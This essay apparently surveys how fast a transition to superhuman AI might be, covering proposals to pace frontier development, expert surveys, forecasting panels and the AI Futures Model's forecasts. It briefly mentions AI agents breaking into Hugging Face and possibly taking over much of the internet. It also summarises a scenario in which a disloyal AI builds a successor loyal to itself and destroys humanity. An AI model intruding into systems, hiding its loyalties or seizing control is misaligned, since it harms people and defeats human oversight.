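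In his November 2026 essay on the intelligence explosion, Noah Smith argues that whether AI becomes dangerously capable matters more than whether an explosion gets it there. This seems right as a warning against treating gradual progress as safe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without an intelligence explosion. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet, which would not require one either. But speed still matters. If AI will eventually be able to help someone design a dangerous virus, it makes a great difference whether governments have ten years or ten weeks to build up vaccine production first.

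### Choosing the speed

The speed of the transition is partly up to the people building AI. *AI 2027* illustrates this with two endings, "race" and "slowdown". Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then the more hopeful slowdown ending from roughly the same premises, and they recommend neither.

The story splits into two endings when the fictional company finds evidence that its best AI, which by then does most of its research, is not loyal to it. A Chinese rival is only months behind. In the race ending, the committee in charge keeps using the AI, which builds a successor loyal to itself, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts the AI, brings in outside safety researchers and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. The company still builds superintelligence in 2028, but this one does what it is told. The delay lasts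 only months, so the outcome depends more on what the company does with the delay than on the delay itself. Even the better ending leaves enormous power with a small committee, the third risk in Chan and colleagues' list.

That slowdown depends on one group of people making the right decision under pressure. Later proposals try to make slowing down easier. One is *AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues), which the AI Futures Project published in 2026. Chan and colleagues cite it on how countries could verify that others were keeping to an agreed pace, and whether they could deter a country that tried to race ahead.

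In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that the signatories included chief scientists from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. As Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they asked for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This probably made the statement easier to sign. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

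Amodei went further in September and called for slower progress now. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful AI. Researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes a law with five parts, including outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Under the speed limit, companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Safety and security work is exempt, as Parekh (2026) explains in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

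The idea fits well with Ord's analysis of generation time, because a generation can't be shorter than the waiting period. The table shows how long each generation would take with the full waiting period added.

| Time per generation without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 104 days | 150 days | 180 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 90 days | 120 days |
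| 9 days | 23 days | 69 days | 99 days |

A 14-day wait hardly matters at today's speeds, but it would matter much more if AI cut the time per generation to nine days. A 90-day wait would then make each generation take eleven times as long. The rule would therefore work as a speed limit should, slowing an explosion far more than ordinary progress.

The table overstates the delay, however, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. A company might also avoid the rule by building many slightly improved models, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. Some of the fastest loops Ord describes work by changing the software around a model, and the proposal would need to cover those too.

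### Objections to pacing

Some critics think these proposals are far too weak. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), supposes that six more generations would take AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by a year to a year and a half, much closer to the extra year or two that Amodei says would help. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop altogether, even if nobody else does.

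Amodei rejects stopping as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. Anthropic also argues in its June essay that one company stopping alone would mainly change who was in front. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. The strength of his reply depends on how likely the disaster is and how long one company's withdrawal would delay it, and the two sides disagree about both.

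Companies that would all prefer a slower race can still be afraid to slow down first. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they cooperated. Scientific American quoted a sceptic in June who said that Elon Musk would never slow down. In September, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's plan, as Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. That is encouraging, but agreeing in public is easy. Anthropic's actions are better evidence. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" in such a close race (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Yet it would not adopt on its own the longer wait it recommends for everyone. The Straits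 Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interprets the gap as a sign of pressure from investors.

A law could solve this problem within one country, because no company would fall behind a domestic rival by obeying it. The problem is harder to solve between countries. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly carried on during a pause could take the lead. Countries would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Past arms treaties show that compliance can be verified, but the systems for doing so took decades to build.

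Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China's. If each wait caused its full delay and China did not slow down, two waits of 90 days would use up a six-month lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such as the tighter export controls Amodei wants. This argument supports a short wait more strongly than a long series of waits.

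Other critics distrust the people who would set the pace. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive asked everybody to slow down. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule might also let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

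The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison (2026) quotes, suggested barring the company with the best model from using it for frontier AI research, while allowing everyone else to do so. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement himself, and proposed the rule to test whether people who say they do are sincere. The rule would reduce the imbalance of power, but it might not stop progress for long, since a rival could use the best model to build a better one.

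### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

People can change the speed of AI development, so forecasters of superhuman AI must either guess what people will do or set the question aside. Many set it aside, as the AI Futures Project does in its dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher. This makes sense for a group that studies technology rather than politics, but its probabilities then apply only to futures without a deliberate and substantial slowdown.

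Turning such a number into an overall forecast also requires the chance of a slowdown and the chance that the milestone arrives on time despite one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. With a 30% chance of a slowdown and a 10% chance of meeting the date despite one, the overall probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%.

Even this may be too high, because governments are more likely to step in when progress is alarmingly fast. Imagine 200 possible futures. In 100 of them AI research goes quickly, and 90 of these would reach the milestone by 2028 if left alone. In the other 100 it goes slowly, and only 10 would. The chance of reaching the milestone without intervention is therefore 50%. Now suppose that governments slow AI down in half of the quick futures and a tenth of the slow ones, and that a slowdown always prevents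 the milestone from arriving in time. Then 45 of the quick futures and 9 of the slow ones still reach it, which lowers the chance to 27%. Slowdowns happen in 60 of the 200 futures, or 30%, and reducing the 50% by that share would have given 35%.

The numbers are made up, but the direction of the error is real. The faster a forecaster expects AI to advance, the more likely it is that someone will intervene, so the conditional forecasts that predict the fastest progress may need the largest corrections.

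It is also unclear what counts as a substantial slowdown. Anthropic's six-week delay probably doesn't count, since it is small compared with the uncertainty in any of these dates. A legal wait of 90 days per generation might, because it could add up to nearly a year over four generations. Two forecasters who agree about the technology and what governments will do could still publish different dates if only one treats such a law as part of the normal course of events.

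## What do surveys and forecasting panels say?

Surveys rarely ask experts directly whether the transition to superhuman AI will be fast or gradual. Most ask a related question, such as whether automated research would make progress much faster, how capable AI will be in a given year, or how soon vastly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI. A person can consistently give a high number for one of these and a low number for another, so a percentage means little without the question that was asked.

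### Would automated research make progress much faster?

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the latest one in late 2023 and published it in a journal in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They invited people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied. Sarma and colleagues describe it as the most recent large expert survey as of early 2026, so even the newest answers from such surveys were given before AI agents could do a day's programming.

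Some respondents judged how likely a modern version of Good's argument was to be broadly correct. In this version, AI does nearly all research and development, which speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

In 2016, AI researchers first rated the argument that AI could rapidly speed up its own progress, and they disagreed widely. About 12% called it quite likely to be correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. In 2022, 54% gave it at least an "about even" chance, and a majority did so again in 2023. Opinion seems to have moved little between 2016 and 2023, despite major changes in AI.

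In 2016, only 29% of the researchers chose an answer above "about even", which covered everything from 41% to 60%. The results are often summarized as showing that most AI researchers give the argument at least an even chance, which makes them sound more convinced than they were. But the argument also makes a strong claim, because it concerns technology in general. Someone who expects AI alone to improve ten times faster, while slow experiments hold back medicine and manufacturing, should reject it.

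A pilot survey in 2025 used a lower threshold and set a deadline. METR (2025) ran it with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to get accurate predictions from groups. Eight participants had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress. The other ten were superforecasters, people whose predictions in past tournaments were unusually accurate.

The participants forecast "effective compute", which combines the gains from bigger training runs and better methods in one number. It measures how much more computing power developers would have needed to match a new model using an older model's methods. If a company doubles its compute and finds a method that needs half as much for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold.

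The question was whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That is a threefold acceleration, but the yearly growth factor would have to much more than triple. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold in six years, and matching that in two years would take a thousandfold increase each year.

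The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought that the supply of chips was unlikely to accelerate much, and that a rapid acceleration would most likely come from improvements made after a model's initial training.

The two years have to start by January 2027 to finish in time, but progress needn't be three times faster throughout. If 2027 brought two years' worth of progress at the old pace, four years' worth in 2028 would be enough. The chance may also be higher than it looked in 2025, because the speedup that Epoch AI found in 2024 and the one that METR later found at Anthropic would together make progress nearly four times as fast as before. But Epoch AI's index doesn't measure effective compute, and METR's figure covers only one company.

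METR also asked how the forecasts would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' rose from 20% to 20.5%. METR concludes that such a result would settle most of the disagreement between the groups. The experts' small change is odd, given how impressive the achievement would be. They may have expected it already, or the median of eight people may be too unstable to interpret.

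The experts changed their forecasts much more when asked to suppose that a panel of specialists agreed AI could replace human researchers. In that case, they thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not. Some superforecasters remained far more sceptical. Neither group thought AI beating people at day-long research tasks would mean much, because many participants expected that by 2027 anyway.

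### How capable will AI be by 2030?

The most detailed recent forecasts come from a panel that answers new questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and first three waves. The Forecasting Research Institute started the panel in June 2025 with 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff from leading AI companies. About 40% work in computer science, 35% in policy, 15% in industry and 10% in economics. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the second wave, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public replied.

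In the first wave, in summer 2025, panelists read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than that person's salary for the same working time. The descriptions cover what AI can do, whether or not people use it.

| Area | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
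| Overall role | A capable assistant | An effective collaborator | Competes with the best human minds and can surpass them |
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student, while nearly all breakthroughs come from people | Automated laboratories with human assistants make rapid but incremental advances | Cuts years of research to days, weeks or months and creates revolutionary technologies |
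| Software | Completes about half of freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | Completes almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | Outperforms every human freelancer |
| Writing and music | Respectable short stories, and songs equal to a major label's releases | Novels that need only normal editing, and songs equal to the best releases | Novels and albums good enough for top prizes |
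| Business | Resolves most customer complaints alongside human staff | Can replace nearly all customer service staff and run projects lasting several days | Can run companies like a highly competent chief executive |
| Cars | None can drive themselves everywhere | Drive themselves anywhere a person could | Are 99.9% safer than human drivers, even off-road |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers slowly, with some help | Do both in any American home as fast as most people | Do household jobs anywhere in the world, including plumbing repairs, faster than most people |
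| Factory robots | Repeat specific precise tasks | Switch between tasks without much reprogramming | Perform the full range of highly skilled manual tasks |

All three groups gave moderate progress the highest probability. On average, the experts gave slow progress 28% and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The groups differed mainly on rapid progress.

| Group | Average for rapid progress | Middle half of the answers | Highest tenth of the answers |
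|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 23% | 10–30% | 50% or more |
| Superforecasters | 14% | 5–19% | 35% or more |
| Public | 26% | 12–35% | 50% or more |

The public's figure is unusual because the public expected less progress than the experts did on most of the panel's other questions, such as the future share of taxi rides in driverless cars.

Panelists were asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress, so these percentages aren't quite probabilities. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects some panelists to disagree, might forecast that 23% will choose "rapid" while giving it no chance of winning a majority. Another expert might think "rapid" will get either just over half the votes or none at all. An expected share of 23% would then imply a chance of almost 46% that it wins. The published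 average is consistent with both views, but Murphy and colleagues call it a 23% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute later reworded part of the paper to match the question.

Each description also combines abilities that could arrive years apart. One panelist expected rapid progress in most areas but only moderate progress in robotics. If AI could do all AI research by 2030 but no robot could fix a sink, voters might be unsure which description fits best.

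The rapid scenario also differs from an intelligence explosion. Steady progress could produce it if the pace were high enough, and an explosion that started in 2031 would come too late to count. Experts who considered the scenario's effect on the American economy expected growth to rise to only about 4% a year, whereas even a slow takeoff on Christiano's test requires about 19% a year worldwide.

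In their written explanations, panelists who gave the rapid scenario more weight often cited METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, and many mentioned AI improving itself. One expert called the rapid scenario "unhinged." Those who expected slow progress pointed to energy, training data and the cost of compute, or thought that today's language models would need a fundamental redesign.

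The disagreement doesn't follow professional lines. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs on every question with a clear link to AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

### How the panel's expectations have moved

By 2026 the panel expected somewhat more from AI than it had a year earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. That wave repeated a question from the first about how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. The question uses a scale from the writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and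 the rise of humans at level 10.

| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The averages follow the same people over time, so the rise isn't due to a change in who answered. Superforecasters moved most and nearly caught up with the experts. In 2025, they most often ranked AI level with credit cards, and nine months later with electricity. But about 74% of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

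The question measures AI's eventual effects, which could arrive gradually or quickly, so a higher score is only weak evidence that the panel now expects a faster transition.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on an earlier wave, the fourth, held in November and December 2025. The questions covered hiring, data centres and difficult programming tests because some experts expect automated AI research to set off an explosion. The median expert thought the best score on one hard programming test would reach 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached that score soon after the survey closed.

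### From human-level AI to something far better

The eighth wave also included a question about AGI, defined as a commercial AI system that can beat nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

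The 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century makes the overall forecast later than it looks. Multiplying the medians gives the typical expert roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. This also makes it harder to read the first-wave result as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. It would be strange for the median expert to give AGI only about 20% by 2039 if the panel gave 23% to AI that outworks nearly everyone by 2030. The two forecasts are much more consistent if the 23% is an expected share of votes.

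The 2047 date for machines that outperform people at every task, including physical ones, comes from Grace and colleagues' survey. Sarma and colleagues report that this date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's edition, and that the date for the full automation of labour was 48 years earlier. The panel's experts expected AGI about a decade later than 2047, even though their definition covers only non-physical work and so should be met sooner. This suggests a real disagreement between the two groups, but the panel's question also requires most panelists to agree that AGI has arrived, which could take years.

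Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, have shortened even more. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts for two definitions of AGI went from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025. These forecasts, too, are for when the transition starts.

In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, to which 738 researchers replied, the median answer was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of human-level AI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. The remaining 40% or so covers the possibility that this takes longer than 30 years or never happens. This is the most direct evidence from any large survey about the length of the transition, and it favours a gradual one.

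The survey predates ChatGPT, however, and its starting point, human-level AI, matters a great deal. To count as human-level, AI has to beat people at every task. A system could become superhuman at AI research and design many generations of successors while still being worse than a nurse at lifting a patient. An intelligence explosion might already be over by the time AI met the survey's definition.

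### Good and bad outcomes

In the 2023 survey, 68% of AI researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of extremely good outcomes. In the 2022 edition, the median researcher gave a 10% chance of an extremely good long-run outcome and a 5% chance of an extremely bad one.

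The panel's ninth wave, unlike these questions, separates fast transitions from gradual ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the probabilities panelists gave for a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave one set of probabilities assuming slow progress up to 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. The table shows the median expert's answers, from May and June 2026.

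| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five over the longer periods and by more than twelve up to 2030. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before one on this scale could happen.

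The gap between the columns isn't all caused by speed, because the two scenarios also end at different levels, with a capable assistant in one and AI that surpasses the best people in the other. AI that took until 2045 to surpass the best people might be nearly as dangerous as AI that did so by 2030. To isolate the effect of speed, a survey would have to compare two scenarios that reach the same level at different times.

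The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts, without assuming either scenario, put the risk at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. They thought smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the public.

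Experts and superforecasters were much further apart in METR's pilot. METR asked them about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in a single year and an increase in the risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed that AI progress sped up tenfold.

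Their written reasons help explain how two people can agree on how fast AI will improve and still differ fortyfold on its effects. The experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to transform energy use. Superforecasters were divided on whether it meant AGI at all. They also doubted that AGI would transform energy use, citing physical limits and human intervention.

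### What interviews show that percentages cannot

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had done so previously, nine were academics, and five came from nonprofits or elsewhere in industry. The interviewers asked how AI might speed up AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, what could limit it and what would change the participant's mind.

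Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen of the 25 expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical limits such as compute, so at least 11 people did both. A survey that asked only about the chance of an explosion could have recorded these people as unconcerned, and one that asked only about risk could have recorded them as expecting an explosion.

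Their reasons help explain this combination. In 18 interviews, researchers said automated AI research would make other AI dangers worse because it would improve all of AI's abilities. In 17, they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Neither worry requires progress to become ten times faster. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly.

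The interviews also showed what the predictions depend on. Fifteen people distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI can already produce plenty of both. One company researcher said that once a model can judge its own answers, the shortage of human time would stop holding research back. The percentages don't show whether a researcher who gives an explosion a 10% chance and one who gives it 60% might be waiting for the same evidence.

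Most researchers at leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas and were more sceptical of explosive growth. All the company researchers said their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, and some said their leaders encouraged it. One academic said that raising the subject in a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

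The divide between company researchers and academics has several plausible explanations, and the interviews can't establish which is right. Company researchers have watched AI improve at close range and have seen earlier objections fail. People who already believed in rapid progress may also have been more likely to join those companies, which have a financial interest in impressive predictions. Academics have seen many promises in the field go unmet, and they are rewarded professionally for criticism. The divide is also incomplete, since one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a researcher at a leading company expected gradual change.

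This divide seems to conflict with the panel's results, where experts' answers barely differed by profession. The panel is far larger, so it is the better guide to whether such groups differ in general. But its industry category is broader than the handful of companies in the interviews, and its questions covered many subjects besides AI research. The divide could therefore exist among people close to AI research but not in a wider group.

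Field and colleagues interviewed only 25 people and did not choose them at random, so the interviews can't show how common any view is. Ten participants came through personal contacts or recommendations, and others had written about self-improving AI or presented at workshops on related subjects. The participants had probably thought more about an intelligence explosion than most AI researchers have. One author alone developed the categories for the answers, and an AI model helped classify some of the answers.

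### Which results are comparable

| Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016, 2022 and 2023 | Is the argument for an intelligence explosion broadly correct? | At least "about even" for 50%, 54% and a majority |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Will AI be vastly better than humans at every profession soon after human-level AI? | Median 10% within two years and 60% within 30 |
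| AI researchers, 2023 | When will machines outperform people at every task? | Even odds by 2047 |
| Panel, summer 2025 | What share of the panel will choose "rapid progress" in 2030? | Average 23% from experts, 14% from superforecasters, 26% from the public |
| Panel, April–May 2026 | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when? | Median 80% from experts and superforecasters, with median years of 2050 and 2047 if it happens |
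| Panel experts, May–June 2026 | Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2100? | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Pilot, 2025 | Will AI progress become three times faster for two years before 2029? | Median 20% from experts, 8% from superforecasters |
| Interviews, 2025 | Is automated AI research among the gravest AI risks? | Yes from 20 of 25 |

Comparisons are safest between groups that answered the same question at the same time. Superforecasters gave lower figures than experts for both the rapid scenario and the threefold acceleration, so the direction of that difference looks fairly reliable. The size of the difference is less reliable because the pilot's eight experts included specialists in forecasting AI, while the panel's experts come from a much broader range of fields. Answers from different times can also be compared when the wording stays the same, as it did for the intelligence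 explosion argument and for AI's effect on society by 2040.

The percentages for the argument and the pilot can't be compared directly, though both concern acceleration. The argument is about technology in general and applies only once AI already does nearly all research, whereas the pilot's percentages also reflect the chance that AI won't get that far before 2029. Someone who thinks the argument is 60% likely to be correct, but sees only a 20% chance of automating research in time, might answer the pilot's question with about 12%, plus a little for other causes of acceleration.

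The panel's 23% is a forecast of how people will vote on AI's abilities in 2030. It is the easiest figure to misuse, because it looks like the probability of a fast transition. It can't be averaged with the pilot's 20%, even though the two numbers happen to be close.

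## What probabilities do individual forecasters and their models give?

Some individual forecasters publish the assumptions behind their forecasts, which a survey average can't show. The AI Futures Project does this most thoroughly. Its AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, calculates dates and probabilities for each milestone from a forecaster's assumptions about AI research, and anyone can change those assumptions on its website.

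### How the AI Futures Model works

The model tracks effective compute, which rises when the leading company gets more chips or finds better methods. It first estimates how much effective compute would produce an Automated Coder. The original version used METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. A forecaster guessed what length would be enough, and the model estimated from past progress how much more effective compute AI would need to reach it.

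The forecast date depends heavily on how the length of tasks AI can complete grows. If AI still needed ten more doublings, a doubling time of 4 months instead of 5.5 would bring the Automated Coder 15 months closer. The AI Futures Project also expects each doubling to take less time than the last, because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite score. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, calculated in December 2025 that ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time, would delay the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If that constant doubling time were about four months, the date would be 2030.

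Once AI has automated coding, experiments take less work to program, but the supply of chips still limits how many a company can run. Progress then depends increasingly on research taste, which determines how much the company learns from each experiment. The model estimates how fast AI's taste will improve from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. In the model, an AI counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher when its taste matches that of the best human researcher.

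Better coding and better taste speed up software progress, which raises effective compute, which improves coding and taste again. If only taste improves, this loop accelerates when b is below 1, where b is the time AI takes to double its speedup of research divided by the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months when b is 0.7 and about 45 months when b is 1.2.

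The older model behind *AI 2027* used a b of about 0.7. With median inputs from Eli Lifland, another author of the scenario, the new model gives 1.2, so better taste alone would not keep progress accelerating. But Lifland is very unsure of those inputs. In his simulations, b was below 1 in 38% of runs and no higher than in the older model in 17%. The transition can also be quick when b is above 1, because the supply of chips keeps growing in the model.

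These percentages come from running the model many times. A forecaster gives a range for each uncertain input. The program draws one value from each range, simulates the future, and repeats the process with new values. If 30 runs in 100 reach a milestone by 2028, the model gives it a 30% chance. The output can be no better than the ranges, and the AI Futures Project says that only some of them are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

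The authors also adjust the model's output by hand. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes and because it leaves out possible data shortages.

### How long from automated coding to superintelligence

Most published forecasts are about when AI will reach a milestone. Lifland's December 2025 forecast also covers how long AI will take to get from the Automated Coder milestone to superintelligence, which bears much more directly on whether the transition will be fast or gradual.

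| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| More than 3 years, or never | 57% | 40% |

Lifland forecast a faster transition than the model did because AI could also improve chip design, chip production and the wider economy, none of which the model includes. These improvements take longer to have an effect than software improvements, so they mostly shorten transitions that would otherwise have lasted more than three years. He also thought a company with a huge automated workforce would turn to research that needs more thinking and fewer experiments.

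In the model, the transition tends to be faster when the Automated Coder arrives early, because some assumptions make AI more useful to research both before and after it automates coding. Kokotajlo doubts this link because if the Automated Coder arrives later, far more chips will have accumulated by then, and the first AI to reach that level could improve extremely quickly.

In August 2026 the group lowered its forecasting model's probability of very fast transitions by adding a delay that had been left out. A company has to train an AI model before it can benefit from better software, so software improvements no longer take effect immediately in the forecasting model.

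Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden built a different model for Forethought, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They look at how far AI could improve through better software alone after automating AI research. Their main evidence is how much less compute AI has needed over time to reach the same performance. They raise the resulting estimate of r because better software also makes AI more capable on the same compute. They express all the gains as an increase in the number of parallel researchers.

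Their overall estimate of r, 0.4 to 3.6 with a central value of 1.2, allows for almost any outcome. If extra researchers never got in each other's way, each doubling of efficiency would take about 89% as long as the one before at the central value, 61% as long at the top of the range, and 2.8 times as long at the bottom.

The AI Futures Project considers research taste a more natural measure than the number of parallel workers. Counting workers is open to Tadepalli's objection that no number of weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. But efficiency is much easier to measure than taste, so the project has to rely more on guesswork.

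### Nineteen months of revisions

The authors' forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier during 2026. They also changed which milestone they were forecasting, so the revisions are easy to misread.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
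| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

The "superhuman coder" milestone of April 2025 was more demanding than today's Automated Coder. To reach it, an AI had to match what a company could do with 30 times as many programmers, each as good as its best one and working 30 times faster.

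In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the timeline in the *AI 2027* scenario was close to lead author Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing in early 2024. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but shifting the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. Kokotajlo had initially thought that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies mainly had to train it to do those.

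In December 2025 the forecast dates moved later, mostly because the model was corrected. In a single run with all of Lifland's inputs at their medians, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old one. About two of those years came from expecting less help from AI before it automated coding. The old model had ignored that research gets harder, and a bug had exaggerated AI's early contribution. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, the need for compute to run experiments added about another, and changes to other inputs accounted for the rest.

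By contrast, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* mainly because AI coding had progressed faster than they expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the length of tasks an Automated Coder would need to complete with 80% reliability from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the forecast date about six months closer. The authors' medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

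They gave a little weight to AI company researchers who kept predicting even earlier dates, but noted that many other researchers expected later ones. If nobody at the companies had thought an Automated Coder was possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.

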